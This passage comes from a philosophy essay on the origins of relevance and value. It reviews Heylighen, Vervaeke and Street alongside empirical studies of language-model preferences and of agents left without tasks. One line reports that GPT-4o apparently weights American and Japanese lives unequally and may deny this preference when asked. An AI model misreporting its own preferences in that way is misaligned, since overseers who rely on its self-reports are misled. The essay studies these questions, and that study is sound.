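Two things learned from one source can still be separated. A boy who learns arithmetic and table manners from his grandmother may later keep the arithmetic and drop the manners. Heylighen argues more persuasively that a system needs values to ignore what is irrelevant, so removing them would bring back the frame problem.

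This conflates relevance with value. To write a convincing detective story, a model has to work out what is relevant to the murderer as well as to the detective, such as the unlocked window, the dog and the time of the last train. That knowledge serves either character's goal. So a model's learned sense of relevance might work about as well for a goal its trainers would hate, provided people have written enough about pursuing such goals.

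Heylighen also argues that a developer who forced a model to maximise a single quantity would make it less intelligent. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, the model would need to consider termites, rust, meteorites and nesting birds. Replacing wood with metal to defeat the termites would increase the risk of rust, and the list would never end. But pursuing a goal doesn't require removing every obstacle. A couple planning an outdoor wedding hire a marquee in case of rain and do not think about meteorites. A machine built to maximise paperclips could use the same learned shortcuts to come up with ten sensible plans, and would then need only ten calculations to compare how many paperclips they would make.

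Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this separation in *Utility Engineering*. They simulated an assembly of American citizens by giving a language model profiles drawn from census data, and had six simulated citizens vote on each of 12,746 questions about which of two outcomes was better. They then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to give the assembly's answers. To protect its other abilities, they penalised any change in its internal activity on ordinary text. On questions held back from training, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

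So developers can change a model's stated preferences without reteaching it about the world from scratch. But the new preferences were still ordinary human ones, and a model might learn to answer a questionnaire as a citizens' assembly would without behaving that way elsewhere. The result makes separation look feasible over a modest range, but leaves open whether anyone could train a very capable model to want only paperclips. Heylighen may well be right that the language models people actually use have broadly human preferences. That would be consistent with the orthogonality thesis, which concerns what minds are possible.

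### Kayaks, horses and asteroids

In their main experiments, Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a language model's preferences form a single ranking. They wrote 500 short outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, receiving a horse, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed pairs of outcomes to 23 models, 18 of them open-source, and made each model choose "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and, in most experiments, asked each question ten times.

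They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much its utility varies from one question to the next. The chance that a model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the horse has an average of 1.4, the kayak has 0.4, and each has a variance of 0.5. The fraction is then 1/√1 = 1, and the model should choose the horse about 84% of the time. If numbers like these also predict choices that the researchers held back, the model is answering much as someone with one slightly noisy ranking would.

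The fit improved as models got larger. The largest models had circular preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x) in fewer than 1% of the groups of three options that the researchers sampled. Coin tosses would produce circular preferences in 25% of groups, because two of the eight ways to settle three pairs are circular. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the first part of this work with seven newer models and four subjects, including animals and countries. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of the held-back choices on average.

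Some models answered "A" to certain questions whichever outcome came first, and others answered "B". Mazeika and colleagues think this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. An indifferent person like Ben might fill in a compulsory questionnaire the same way. Averaging the two orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and their interpretation is plausible because averaging also improved the predictions. But averaging also means that the method cannot distinguish an indifferent model from one with a habit of choosing the first option.

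Many of these preferences look inherited. A language model has no use for a kayak or for $1,000, but when the researchers offered models $1,000 now or a larger sum after one to 60 months, the more capable models came closer to discounting the delayed money as people do, along a hyperbolic curve. On such a curve, money n months away might be worth 1/(1 + 0.1n) of its face value. Then $1,080 next month is worth about $982, so $1,000 today is better. If both payments are a year further off, $1,000 in 12 months is worth about $455 and $1,080 in 13 months about $470, so waiting is better. A person who discounts this way plans to wait for the larger sum but changes her mind when the time comes. The more capable models came closer to this human pattern, which is odd if better reasoning corrects people's preferences, as some of Parfit's readers might hope.

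Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to GPT-4o's choices and calculated that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that the model may deny any such preference when asked directly. Its developers presumably did not intend this ratio, and it is hard to see what reasoning would lead to it.

The preferences of different models also became more similar as the models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this happens because developers train them on overlapping text. Someone who believes that intelligence discovers what is worth wanting could instead argue that more intelligent models are converging on the truth. The unequal weighting of American and Japanese lives makes the second explanation unattractive, but the convergence alone is consistent with both.

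### How stable the preferences are

Other researchers doubt that a language model has one set of preferences to discover. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) lists earlier findings that models' results on questionnaires designed for people changed with the language of the prompt, the response format, the order of the questions and the answer options. Mazeika and colleagues tested for such changes by rewording their questions, translating them into seven languages and placing them after long extracts from software work. The rankings stayed much the same, although the detailed results cover only GPT-4o and its smaller version.

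Two rankings can be highly correlated and still order many neighbouring items differently, so Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a more demanding test in *Incoherent Values?*. They took outcomes from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, forming a ladder from least to most desirable. For example, a ladder might run from a town whose tap water is rarely safe to one whose water is always safe. A model that prefers fairly safe water to a new library should also prefer perfectly safe water to the library. After discarding ladders that failed their checks, the researchers compared each of 100 remaining ladders with 30 fixed alternatives, asking about every pair 20 times. A ladder passed against an alternative if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

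| Model | Passed with reasoning off | Passed with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model did worse than the middle one in both columns, which conflicts with the idea that coherence simply grows with scale. The test is strict, as Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge. A ladder has six steps, and if each step had an independent 90% chance of going the right way, only 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of the ladders would pass. So a model that mostly prefers better water could still fail nearly half the time. Ben would pass every time, because his choices would never fall as the water improved. The researchers therefore added two measures of the overall trend.

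Models of every size did better when they reasoned before answering. Michael Smith thought a fully rational person would make scattered desires fit together, and this looks like a modest version of that. But the reasoning started from preferences the models already had, so it doesn't show that reasoning can supply a first preference.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found a different kind of irregularity, which remained when the researchers kept the prompt and the order of the options fixed. Suppose a model's order of preference is kayak, horse, pony in 60% of its answers and horse, pony, kayak in the other 40%. It will choose the horse over the pony every time, and the kayak over the horse 60% of the time. If these answers came from a single ranking with random noise, the kayak would be at the top and should beat the pony at least as often as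 the horse does, but it beats the pony only 60% of the time. These preferences don't form a circle, so a test for circles would not detect the problem. The researchers found significant violations of this kind in every model and dataset they tested, and no single ranking with random noise could explain them.

This counts against the claim that each model has one utility function, but it fits Heylighen's view well. The billions of documents a model is trained on come from people who disagree with one another, so he expects its answers to imply different values in different contexts. He thinks this is useful because competing values limit one another.

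Stated preferences may also have little influence on what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* fitted preference rankings and then used them in behavioural experiments, and its subtitle calls the result a "utility-behavior gap". This can happen in people too, as with the patients who squeezed a handle no harder for more money. But money had mattered to those patients before their injuries, whereas a language model's ranking may never have been more than a skill at answering questions about rankings.

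### Agents with nothing to do

A system's choices when it has no task might reveal preferences that did not come from the prompt. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent could save notes and send messages to a human operator, who replied only when an agent wrote first. At the end of each cycle, the program fed the agent's last response back to it and started the next cycle.

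The 18 runs fell into three patterns:

- In seven runs, the agent gave itself a project. One o3 agent began with ant colonies and invented a search method in which simulated ants leave a "negative pheromone" to warn others off bad routes. It wrote code for the method and found four bugs by working through the code, since it had no means of running it.
- In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. One Gemini agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by sending a message, then started by reading its notes instead, and concluded that it should predict broader kinds of action.
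- In seven runs, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature. One Opus agent moved from the Ship of Theseus to theories of consciousness.

GPT-5 and o3 chose projects in all six of their runs, and Opus chose philosophy in all three of its own. Only Grok showed all three patterns. No agent asked for more abilities or tried to continue past the end of its session, as Heylighen would predict for systems with no drive to keep themselves going.

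In effect, however, the agents did have a task. Their instructions allowed them to do what they wanted, but also said they were "designed for continuous exploration" and had to choose what to explore, so an agent that did nothing would have been disobeying. The Gemini agent asked the operator about its purpose and learned that it was there for unguided exploration. The program also restarted the agents automatically, much as an examiner's questions restarted Habib's professor, who otherwise sat thinking of nothing. The three runs per model are also less independent than they might seem, because Szeider used settings that make a model's output nearly the same each time.

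Shapira and colleagues saw almost the opposite. Their agents, which ran on Claude Opus and Kimi K2.5, had email accounts, could run programs, and could schedule their own work. By default, each agent received a prompt every 30 minutes to go through a checklist and report anything that needed attention, or to give a set reply if nothing did. The agents very rarely used these opportunities to pursue a goal over time. They asked people for detailed instructions, in one case even after a person had told the agent to act autonomously. Faults in the scheduling software may explain part of this, but the researchers saw no unprompted projects even after they fixed the faults.

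Agents instructed to explore did so, and agents allowed to report nothing mostly waited. This is good evidence for Heylighen's claim that goals come from outside the model. In Szeider's study, however, different models behaved differently even though every agent received the same prompt, so something besides the prompt also affected their behavior. Szeider attributes the differences to training. If the companies used much the same public text, later training is the more likely cause. A model that was rewarded for finishing work may tend to invent work to finish. That tendency is a disposition of sorts and could matter in practice, but no agent had to arrive at it by reasoning.

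### Finding Dracula's victims

Even a language model with a clear task can miss what is relevant to it. *Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the question of how many people Dracula kills on the voyage to England and during his stay there. Bram Stoker's novel is made up of letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings. A newspaper reports an unidentified corpse tied to the helm of a ship. The captain wrote in his log that he planned to tie his hands to the wheel, and the crew had seen a tall, thin, pale stranger on board. Someone who reads only the newspaper has no reason to connect the corpse with Dracula. The researchers tried nine existing methods of answering questions about long collections of documents, and all of them missed the deaths on the ship.

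Their own method, R3Con, has three phases:

1. A model summarises what each document contributes to the question. It then does this again for each document, with the first summaries of all the other documents in view. In the second round, it can recognise the corpse as the captain.
2. The model designs a structure for the information, such as a table of victims with the cause of death and the evidence, and fills it in from the original documents.
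3. An agent that can write code uses the summaries and the table to work out the answer.

R3Con found all 13 victims. On two sets of test questions about subjects such as finance, law and science, it beat the best other method by about 20 and 8 percentage points. It also allowed a small model to do better than a much larger one.

The method identifies what is relevant to a question, not what is valuable. If someone asked what cargo the ship carried, it would treat the captain's hands as unimportant. It works without a preference for keeping sailors alive or a judgment about whether the question is worth answering. Engineers can therefore improve a system's ability to identify what is relevant without giving it a new final preference, which is hard to reconcile with Heylighen's view that the two cannot be separated.

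Theologitis and colleagues took their principles from John Vervaeke's theory of relevance realization. Vervaeke later joined Jaeger in arguing that no algorithm can fully capture how organisms realize relevance. R3Con begins with a well-defined question and a fixed set of documents, so it does not refute that argument. It also reads every document at least three times, which for 300 documents means 600 summaries and 300 further readings to fill in the table. Dennett's robots, with a bomb about to go off, would not have had time for this. The model's training helps it pass quickly over most of each page, but the method does not show how to decide which pages to leave unread.

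In *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cannon notes that AI researchers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals or solve problems, and so take the problem as given. Cannon proposes making machines more like people, with bodies and surroundings that make the same things relevant to them. Language models are some evidence that a system can learn much of what matters to people from text alone. A body might still help it learn things that people seldom write down because everyone already knows them.

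### Where a language model's values came from

Someone might offer language models as a counterexample to the argument about preferences. Training starts from random numbers and a score for predicting the next word, which contains nothing about floods or kayaks. It ends with a system that, when asked, ranks a dry bedroom above a flooded one. Improving at prediction can seem to have moved the system from Ben's scores to Anna's.

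But prediction required the system to learn a fact about people, that they prefer dry bedrooms. A good predictor could use that fact to write Anna's diary or Ben's. If every author in the training text had loved damp, the same procedure would presumably have produced a model that recommended removing slates. After the model learned to predict text, feedback from trainers made it answer in ways they approved of. Developers chose the prediction score as a criterion, and the adjustments that followed were more like natural selection than reasoning from premises. So language models don't refute Step 5, the claim that a system's reasoning cannot have produced its first preference.

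Language models therefore inherit their values from the people who wrote the text and gave the feedback. Extracting those values took a great deal of intelligence, since nobody could have written them all down, but the people already had them. A model may later revise what it inherited, and the results on reasoning suggest that thinking before answering makes its preferences more consistent.

An experiment could give the other side better evidence. Researchers would train equally capable models on texts by people with very different values, without human feedback, and test whether the models' preferences became more alike as their reasoning improved. If each model kept the values of the people who wrote its texts, that would support inheritance. If the models converged on preferences that none of those writers had held, something other than the text would have to explain it, and reasoning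 would be a plausible cause.

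## What an account of relevance and value has to explain

Suppose the experiment showed that each language model keeps the values of the people who wrote its texts. Someone could still ask where those people got their values. They learned many of them from their parents, but so did their parents, and the explanation can't go on forever adding people who already knew what mattered. An account of relevance and value has to avoid this kind of circle. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have made four other demands, usually separately, and the full list is:

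1. **No circularity.** The account must not explain how a system tells what matters by relying on something that can already tell.
2. **Room for error.** The system must be able to get wrong what matters to it.
3. **Ownership.** The value must belong to the system, and not only to whoever made it or uses it.
4. **Influence on action.** The value must be able to affect what the system does.
5. **Growth.** The account must explain how simple values develop into complex ones that conflict with each other and that reasoning can revise.

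Justifying values is a separate task. An account could meet all five requirements and still leave open whether anything is worth valuing.

### No hidden judge

Economists predict people's behaviour by assuming that people are self-interested, knowledgeable and rational. Dennett (1974), in *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away*, points out that this leaves psychologists to explain how creatures that fit the assumption come to exist. In his view, psychologists must do this without assuming intelligence. If they explain behaviour by putting a clever little person in the head who reads reports from the senses and decides what to do, they still have to explain the little person's intelligence.

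The law of effect, the principle that animals repeat actions that have brought a reward, avoids this mistake. An animal tries various actions and reward strengthens some of them, so nothing has to understand why they worked. Simple versions of the law failed, partly because people can reject a bad plan without trying it. Dennett thinks psychologists keep returning to the law because they need some explanation of this general kind, and he suggests that some of the trying out happens inside the head.

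Daniel Dennett has argued that a theory can explain a person's intelligence by positing little people inside the head, as long as each is less intelligent than the whole person. A post office can similarly deliver a letter to the right house even if each clerk reads only one line of the address. R2D1, Dennett's imagined robot that labels implications as irrelevant, fails this test as an explanation of relevance, because the part that does the labelling must already distinguish what is relevant from what is not.

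Vervaeke, in *The Metaphysics of Mattering*, applies the same rule to relevance. If a process needs a sense of relevance in order to work, it cannot be where that sense ultimately comes from. He thinks this excludes several obvious candidates:

- **Representation.** Someone who sees an object as a pencil picks out a few of its properties and ignores the rest. She could also have seen it as a weapon or as a souvenir of California.
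- **Inference.** "It will be windy tomorrow" has endless implications. Which of them a person draws depends on whether she plans to go sailing or stay in and watch films.
- **Rules.** "Be kind" does not specify how. Someone who is kind to a student in the way he is kind to his partner has made a serious mistake, and a rule about how to apply the first rule would need another rule.

These are good arguments against tracing a person's whole sense of relevance to her own representations, inferences or rules, but they don't show that a system must judge what is relevant before it can represent anything. Natural selection determined what *E. coli* responds to without any judgement of relevance. The bacterium registers galactose and ignores most other things because cells with a receptor for it left more descendants.

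### Trade-offs that do the judge's work

Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards (2012) set out a framework for explaining relevance realization, the ability to pick out what is relevant, in *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science*. They hold that there can be no scientific theory of relevance itself, only of the processes by which a system comes to treat things as relevant.

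Lesser's *The Relevance Problem* quotes a lecture in which Vervaeke gives his reasons. Scientists generalise from samples, so they need categories whose members have important properties in common, keep them, and have them independently of us. A chemist who studies one lump of gold learns about all gold. White things, an example Vervaeke takes from John Stuart Mill, have only their colour in common, so studying one teaches us nothing else about the next. Relevant things are at least as varied. A pen, a knee and today's date could all be relevant to someone this morning and irrelevant by lunchtime.

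This is a good reason not to look for a feature that all relevant things share. Vervaeke's third condition seems too strict, though. Coins are money only because people treat them as money, yet economists still have theories of inflation. A general definition of relevance is possible if it mentions a goal, as Kwisthout's does. But no list of relevant things can hold for every goal and situation. Jaeger and colleagues compare relevance to evolutionary fitness. No trait makes an animal fit everywhere (thick fur helps in the Arctic and not in the Sahara), but biologists can still explain how animals come to suit their surroundings.

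Vervaeke and his colleagues propose pairs of processes that pull in opposite directions, rather than a list. One pair is exploiting (going back to what has worked) and exploring (trying something else). Learning from reward draws an animal back to a good source of food, while inhibition of return, a tendency to avoid what it has just visited, pushes it away.

Suppose an animal has learned to value bush A at 8 and bush B at 5. Each consecutive visit to a bush lowers its pull by 2, and the pull recovers fully as soon as the animal goes elsewhere.

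| Visit | Pull of bush A | Pull of bush B | The animal goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | A |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | A |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | B |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | A |

The animal makes two visits to A for every visit to B. If A were worth 12, it would make four visits to A for every visit to B. It spends more time at the better bush but checks the other often enough to notice if it improves, and no part of it decides when to explore. With no inhibition of return, it would never visit B. If each visit took off 10, it would alternate between the two, whether A was worth 8 or 12.

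Other trade-offs work similarly. An animal that gets sick after eating a red berry could avoid all red berries, which is easy to remember but means missing some good meals. Or it could avoid only that bush, and perhaps get sick at the next. Neither policy is best in every environment, so Vervaeke and his co-authors think that brains keep shifting between general rules and particular cases. They describe the wider conflict as one between efficiency and resilience, since a brain that saves effort on everything has no spare capacity when conditions change.

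Vervaeke's argument that relevance realization is not algorithmic rules out only algorithms that require certainty. He says that algorithms work to standards of certainty and that nobody could check everything in a room. But the rule for the two bushes is an algorithm, and it gives no guarantee about where the best berries are.

The trade-offs meet the first requirement for relevance, because none of the parts depends on knowledge of what is relevant, but they do not meet it for value. The numbers 8 and 5 record how rewarding the berries were, but the trade-off does not explain why berries are a reward. Vervaeke's answer is that living things have needs. A tornado also organises itself, but it will move into conditions that destroy it, whereas a paramecium (a single-celled organism) seeks out conditions that keep it going.

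### Room for error

An account of value has to explain how a system can be wrong about what matters to it. If the system could never be wrong, calling something valuable to it would only mean that the system pursues it. A reward function invented to fit whatever an agent does fails as an account of value because it rules out such errors.

An account of relevance and value has to explain how an organism can be mistaken about what matters. If the standard is what keeps the organism alive, even a bacterium can be mistaken in a minimal sense, because it can swim towards a sugar it cannot use. People can also be wrong about their ends, and theories differ on how wrong they can be.

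Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, explains that a theory can make values depend on our attitudes and still allow for many mistakes about value. On one such theory, a person has a reason to do something if she would judge that she does in reflective equilibrium, the state in which her judgements about value fit with one another and with the facts. The owner of the leaking roof thinks nobody should ever borrow money. She would be wrong by this standard if her other values, once she had thought them through, favoured a loan for the slates.

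On this theory, though, she cannot be wrong about everything she would value after such reflection. Realists think she can, because they hold that some truths about value do not depend on what anyone values. Skarsaune remarks in *Darwin and Moral Realism* that one possible motive for realism is the thought that other theories predict too little risk of error. If Parfit's Tuesday man has made his preferences as coherent as he can, for example, only a realist is likely to say that he is still mistaken. The requirement is weaker than realism, since a theory can meet it by allowing that some mistakes are possible.

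### Ownership

In *Understanding natural language* (1979), the philosopher John Haugeland complained that computers "don't give a damn". *The Prospects for AI*, a set of course notes from Lancaster University, explains that he thought some stories make sense only to someone with a sense of self that events can diminish, as in guilt, shame or embarrassment. For example, a man waves back at a stranger, realises that she was waving at somebody behind him, and turns the wave into smoothing his hair. A reader who has never been embarrassed might think he was only fixing his hair and miss that he was hiding his mistake.

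*Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* (1990) replies that Haugeland had not shown that a system must simulate such feelings to understand them, and that a system could simulate them without having them. Language models make the first part of the reply more plausible, since they can explain why the man touched his hair. But the second part concedes that simulating embarrassment differs from having it. A system that only simulates embarrassment does not mind looking foolish, however well it describes people who do, so ownership is a separate requirement from competence.

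Haugeland's defenders can deny that the model understands the story at all. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) argues that caring and taking responsibility are conditions of understanding, and criticises theories that treat them as additions to it. This position is consistent but hard to test, because no explanation the model gives of the man's gesture could count against it.

It is also difficult to say what makes a value a system's own. Jaeger and colleagues hold that machines have only purposes imposed from outside, while organisms define their own goals. Outside origin cannot be the whole difference, because people also get values from their genes and their parents. Breeders gave collies the urge to herd because farmers wanted their sheep moved, but a collie that herds children is still doing what it wants, even though no farmer wants it done. The General Problem Solver has no comparable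 urge. A programmer can replace its goal with any of the other 26 positions, and the program keeps no tendency to pursue the old one.

Jaeger and colleagues add that real motivation comes from being fragile and mortal. That may be true of every creature that has evolved, but it seems too narrow as a definition, because Homer's gods cannot die and still care who wins the Trojan War.

### Influence on action

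A value that could never affect behaviour would not help to explain behaviour. Natural selection could not have favoured it either, since a cell that valued sugar but never swam towards it would starve just like a cell that did not value sugar and never swam towards it.

If a system's stated rankings have no effect on anything else it does, as some tests of language models suggest, a theory that identifies its values with those rankings fails this requirement. But requiring a value to always lead to action would be too strict. The patients who squeezed a handle no harder when offered more money may still have wanted the money, and people who are asleep still love their children.

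A value has to affect action under suitable conditions, and an account of value must specify those conditions. It is more reasonable to ask whether the value would affect action if the system were working normally than to allow any imaginable change, which would imply that a stone values the seaside because it would walk there if it had legs and liked the sea. The very apathetic patient whose decisions became sensitive to reward again after taking a drug passes the test of normal working.

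### Growth and revision

Human values include fairness and privacy as well as food, so an account that covers only simple needs is incomplete. Street describes how more complex values could have developed. A bird may feel drawn to feed its chicks. A chimpanzee may experience another's help as calling for help in return. People can also put such a judgement into words, reflect on it and reject it.

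Natural selection works only on traits that parents pass on in their genes, and nobody inherits a judgement such as "one ought to help those who help you" that way. Street therefore thinks that selection shaped the simpler tendencies directly, and that these then influenced the judgements. If we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, our considered views about stepchildren would presumably be different.

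People can also resist these tendencies. Skarsaune points out that Christian ethics rejects returning ill for ill, that Nietzsche and some of his followers reject the admiration of altruism, and that most people he knows reject giving outsiders a lower moral status. Street agrees that reflection has greatly changed what people value. But she argues that when people reflect, they always assess some value judgements using others, which they treat as fixed for the time being. This claim is close to step 4 of the argument about preferences.

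Self-maintenance explains how things begin to matter to an organism better than it explains what comes to matter later. To find out how much meaning people have in their lives, Vervaeke asks, among other questions, "what do you want to exist, even if you do not?" A woman of 80 who plants oaks has an answer, and the oaks will do nothing to keep her alive. Vervaeke replies that the mind is autopoietic too, because it grows out of the information it takes in, and he sees a continuum from metabolism to caring about other people. But a cell makes its own enzymes and the woman is making a wood for somebody else, so calling both processes autopoietic does not explain how the first led to the second.

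### Explaining a value and justifying it

Suppose two families have hated each other since their great-grandfathers quarrelled over a well. A historian could explain the hatred completely without showing that either family deserves it. Street uses a similar gap between origins and truth as an argument against realism. Her Darwinian dilemma runs as follows:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Creatures that saw kinship as a reason to harm someone would have left few descendants.
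2. Realists have to say whether this influence has any relation to the independent truths about value that they believe in.
3. If it has none, most of our values are probably wrong. We are like someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. Reflection cannot correct the course, because it tests our values only against other values that came from the same source.
4. If there is a relation, it must be that our ancestors survived better because they could grasp these truths. But this is a poor scientific explanation.
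5. So realism cannot give a satisfactory account of where our values came from.

For step 4, Street offers the rival explanation that judgements about value helped our ancestors by linking situations to useful responses, much as a Venus flytrap responds to an insect by closing. People who took kindness as a reason to be kind in return did well whether or not the judgement was true. She thinks that this explanation is clearer and simpler, since it needs no independent truths, and that it better explains why we make these judgements and not others. She admits that the evolutionary details are speculative.

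Street concludes that truths about value depend on our attitudes. Ben values a flooded bedroom and a dry one equally. If people's reasons for acting depend on what they value, he has not missed any fact, whereas a realist would say that he may have missed one.

Realists have answered in two ways. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the explanation that Street rejects by arguing that the three main objections to it are flawed. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, and Skarsaune argue that evolution could have led us to true beliefs about value without giving us an ability to detect value. Enoch assumes that survival is good, and Skarsaune assumes that pleasure is usually good, and pain usually bad, for the person who feels it.

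Suppose our ancestors who enjoyed sweet fruit ate more of it and left more children. Their descendants enjoy fruit and come to think that eating it is good. If pleasure is good, they are right, because they enjoy it. Evolution produced both the belief and the enjoyment that makes it true. If evolution had made us enjoy lying in cold mud, that would have been good for the same reason. On this view, the goodness of pleasure is still an independent truth, and evolution determined only what gives us pleasure.

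Skarsaune also considers what follows if pleasure is not usually good. Most of our beliefs about value would then probably be false, but he thinks everyone should accept this consequence, since so many of those beliefs concern things like food, health and company. He thinks evolution has less influence on values that have little to do with pleasure, such as returning favours, because people so often reject them.

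This is a good defence because it shows that realism is compatible with what Street says about evolution, but it gives no reason to become a realist. A creature that evolution had shaped to pursue pleasure would probably believe that pleasure was good whether or not it was, so its belief is weak evidence that pleasure is good. *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking* (Koon, 2024) still describes arguments like Street's as a prominent challenge to moral realism.

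### Six proposed sources compared

The table compares six proposed sources of relevance and value. "Yes" means the source could meet the requirement on its own. Justification has no column because it depends more on arguments like Street's and Skarsaune's than on where a value came from.

| Source | No circularity | Room for error | Ownership | Influence on action | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
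| Designers | No | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Partly |
| Natural selection | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Self-maintenance | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Emotion | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Reason itself | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| Learning from others | No | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |

**Designers** already have values, so they cannot be where value first came from. The General Problem Solver's programmers wanted the puzzle solved before the program existed. Ownership is disputed. The collie suggests that a creature can own an urge that people bred into it, but Jaeger and colleagues think an imposed motivation only mimics a real one. The entry for growth is "partly" because a designed system can develop new standards, but only under a reward its designers fixed, as *Absolute Zero* did when it wrote its own exercises.

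Natural selection builds tendencies into the animal without needing a judge. Whether selection leaves room for error is disputed, because it has no standard of its own. A biologist who says that a receptor has misfired must appeal either to what the receptor did for the cell's ancestors or to what the cell needs now. If an exact copy of a bacterium arose by chance, the first standard would not apply, because the copy would have no ancestors. As for growth, selection explains a bird's pull towards its chicks much better than it explains Nietzsche's views.

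Self-maintenance gives a cell a standard that it can fail to meet, but does not by itself make the cell act on that standard. In simulations of cells without receptors, researchers had to choose the connection that kept the cells near food. In real cells, natural selection presumably produced it. Growth is marked "partly" because of the example of the woman planting oaks.

Emotion clearly influences action, and Elliot's bad decisions after his brain damage are some evidence of what happens when that influence weakens. Emotion only partly avoids circularity. Fear can bring a bomb to mind before anyone has reasoned about it, but only if evolution or learning has already connected fear with bombs. People can also learn new emotional responses, as when a pilot comes to dread a red light. Emotions are harder to revise by reasoning, since someone can fear a spider she knows is harmless.

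**Reason itself** is disputed on the two requirements that matter most to the argument about preferences, avoiding circularity and influencing action. If Street is right that reflection always treats some values as fixed, tracing all value to reasoning is circular. Korsgaard would answer that anyone who reflects is already committed to valuing her own humanity. Parfit's Tuesday man could agree that he has a reason to avoid the agony and still book the operation, so recognizing a reason may not be enough to change what someone does. Reason does better than most of the other sources on growth, since people use it to notice conflicts among their values and decide which value should give way.

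**Learning from others** requires others who already have values. Vervaeke calls language models "parasites" on human judgements of relevance, because people decided what to write, what to link to and which answers to reward. The same reasoning would apply to much of what a child knows about what matters. But a child cries from hunger before anyone has taught it anything, so it has some values of its own to connect the lessons to. Ownership of learned values is disputed because they can become a person's own, as surgery did for Kate, while a language model may only have learned which values go with which speaker. Their influence on action is also disputed, because children often act on what they pick up from their parents, but a model can learn to rank outcomes without the ranking much affecting what it does.
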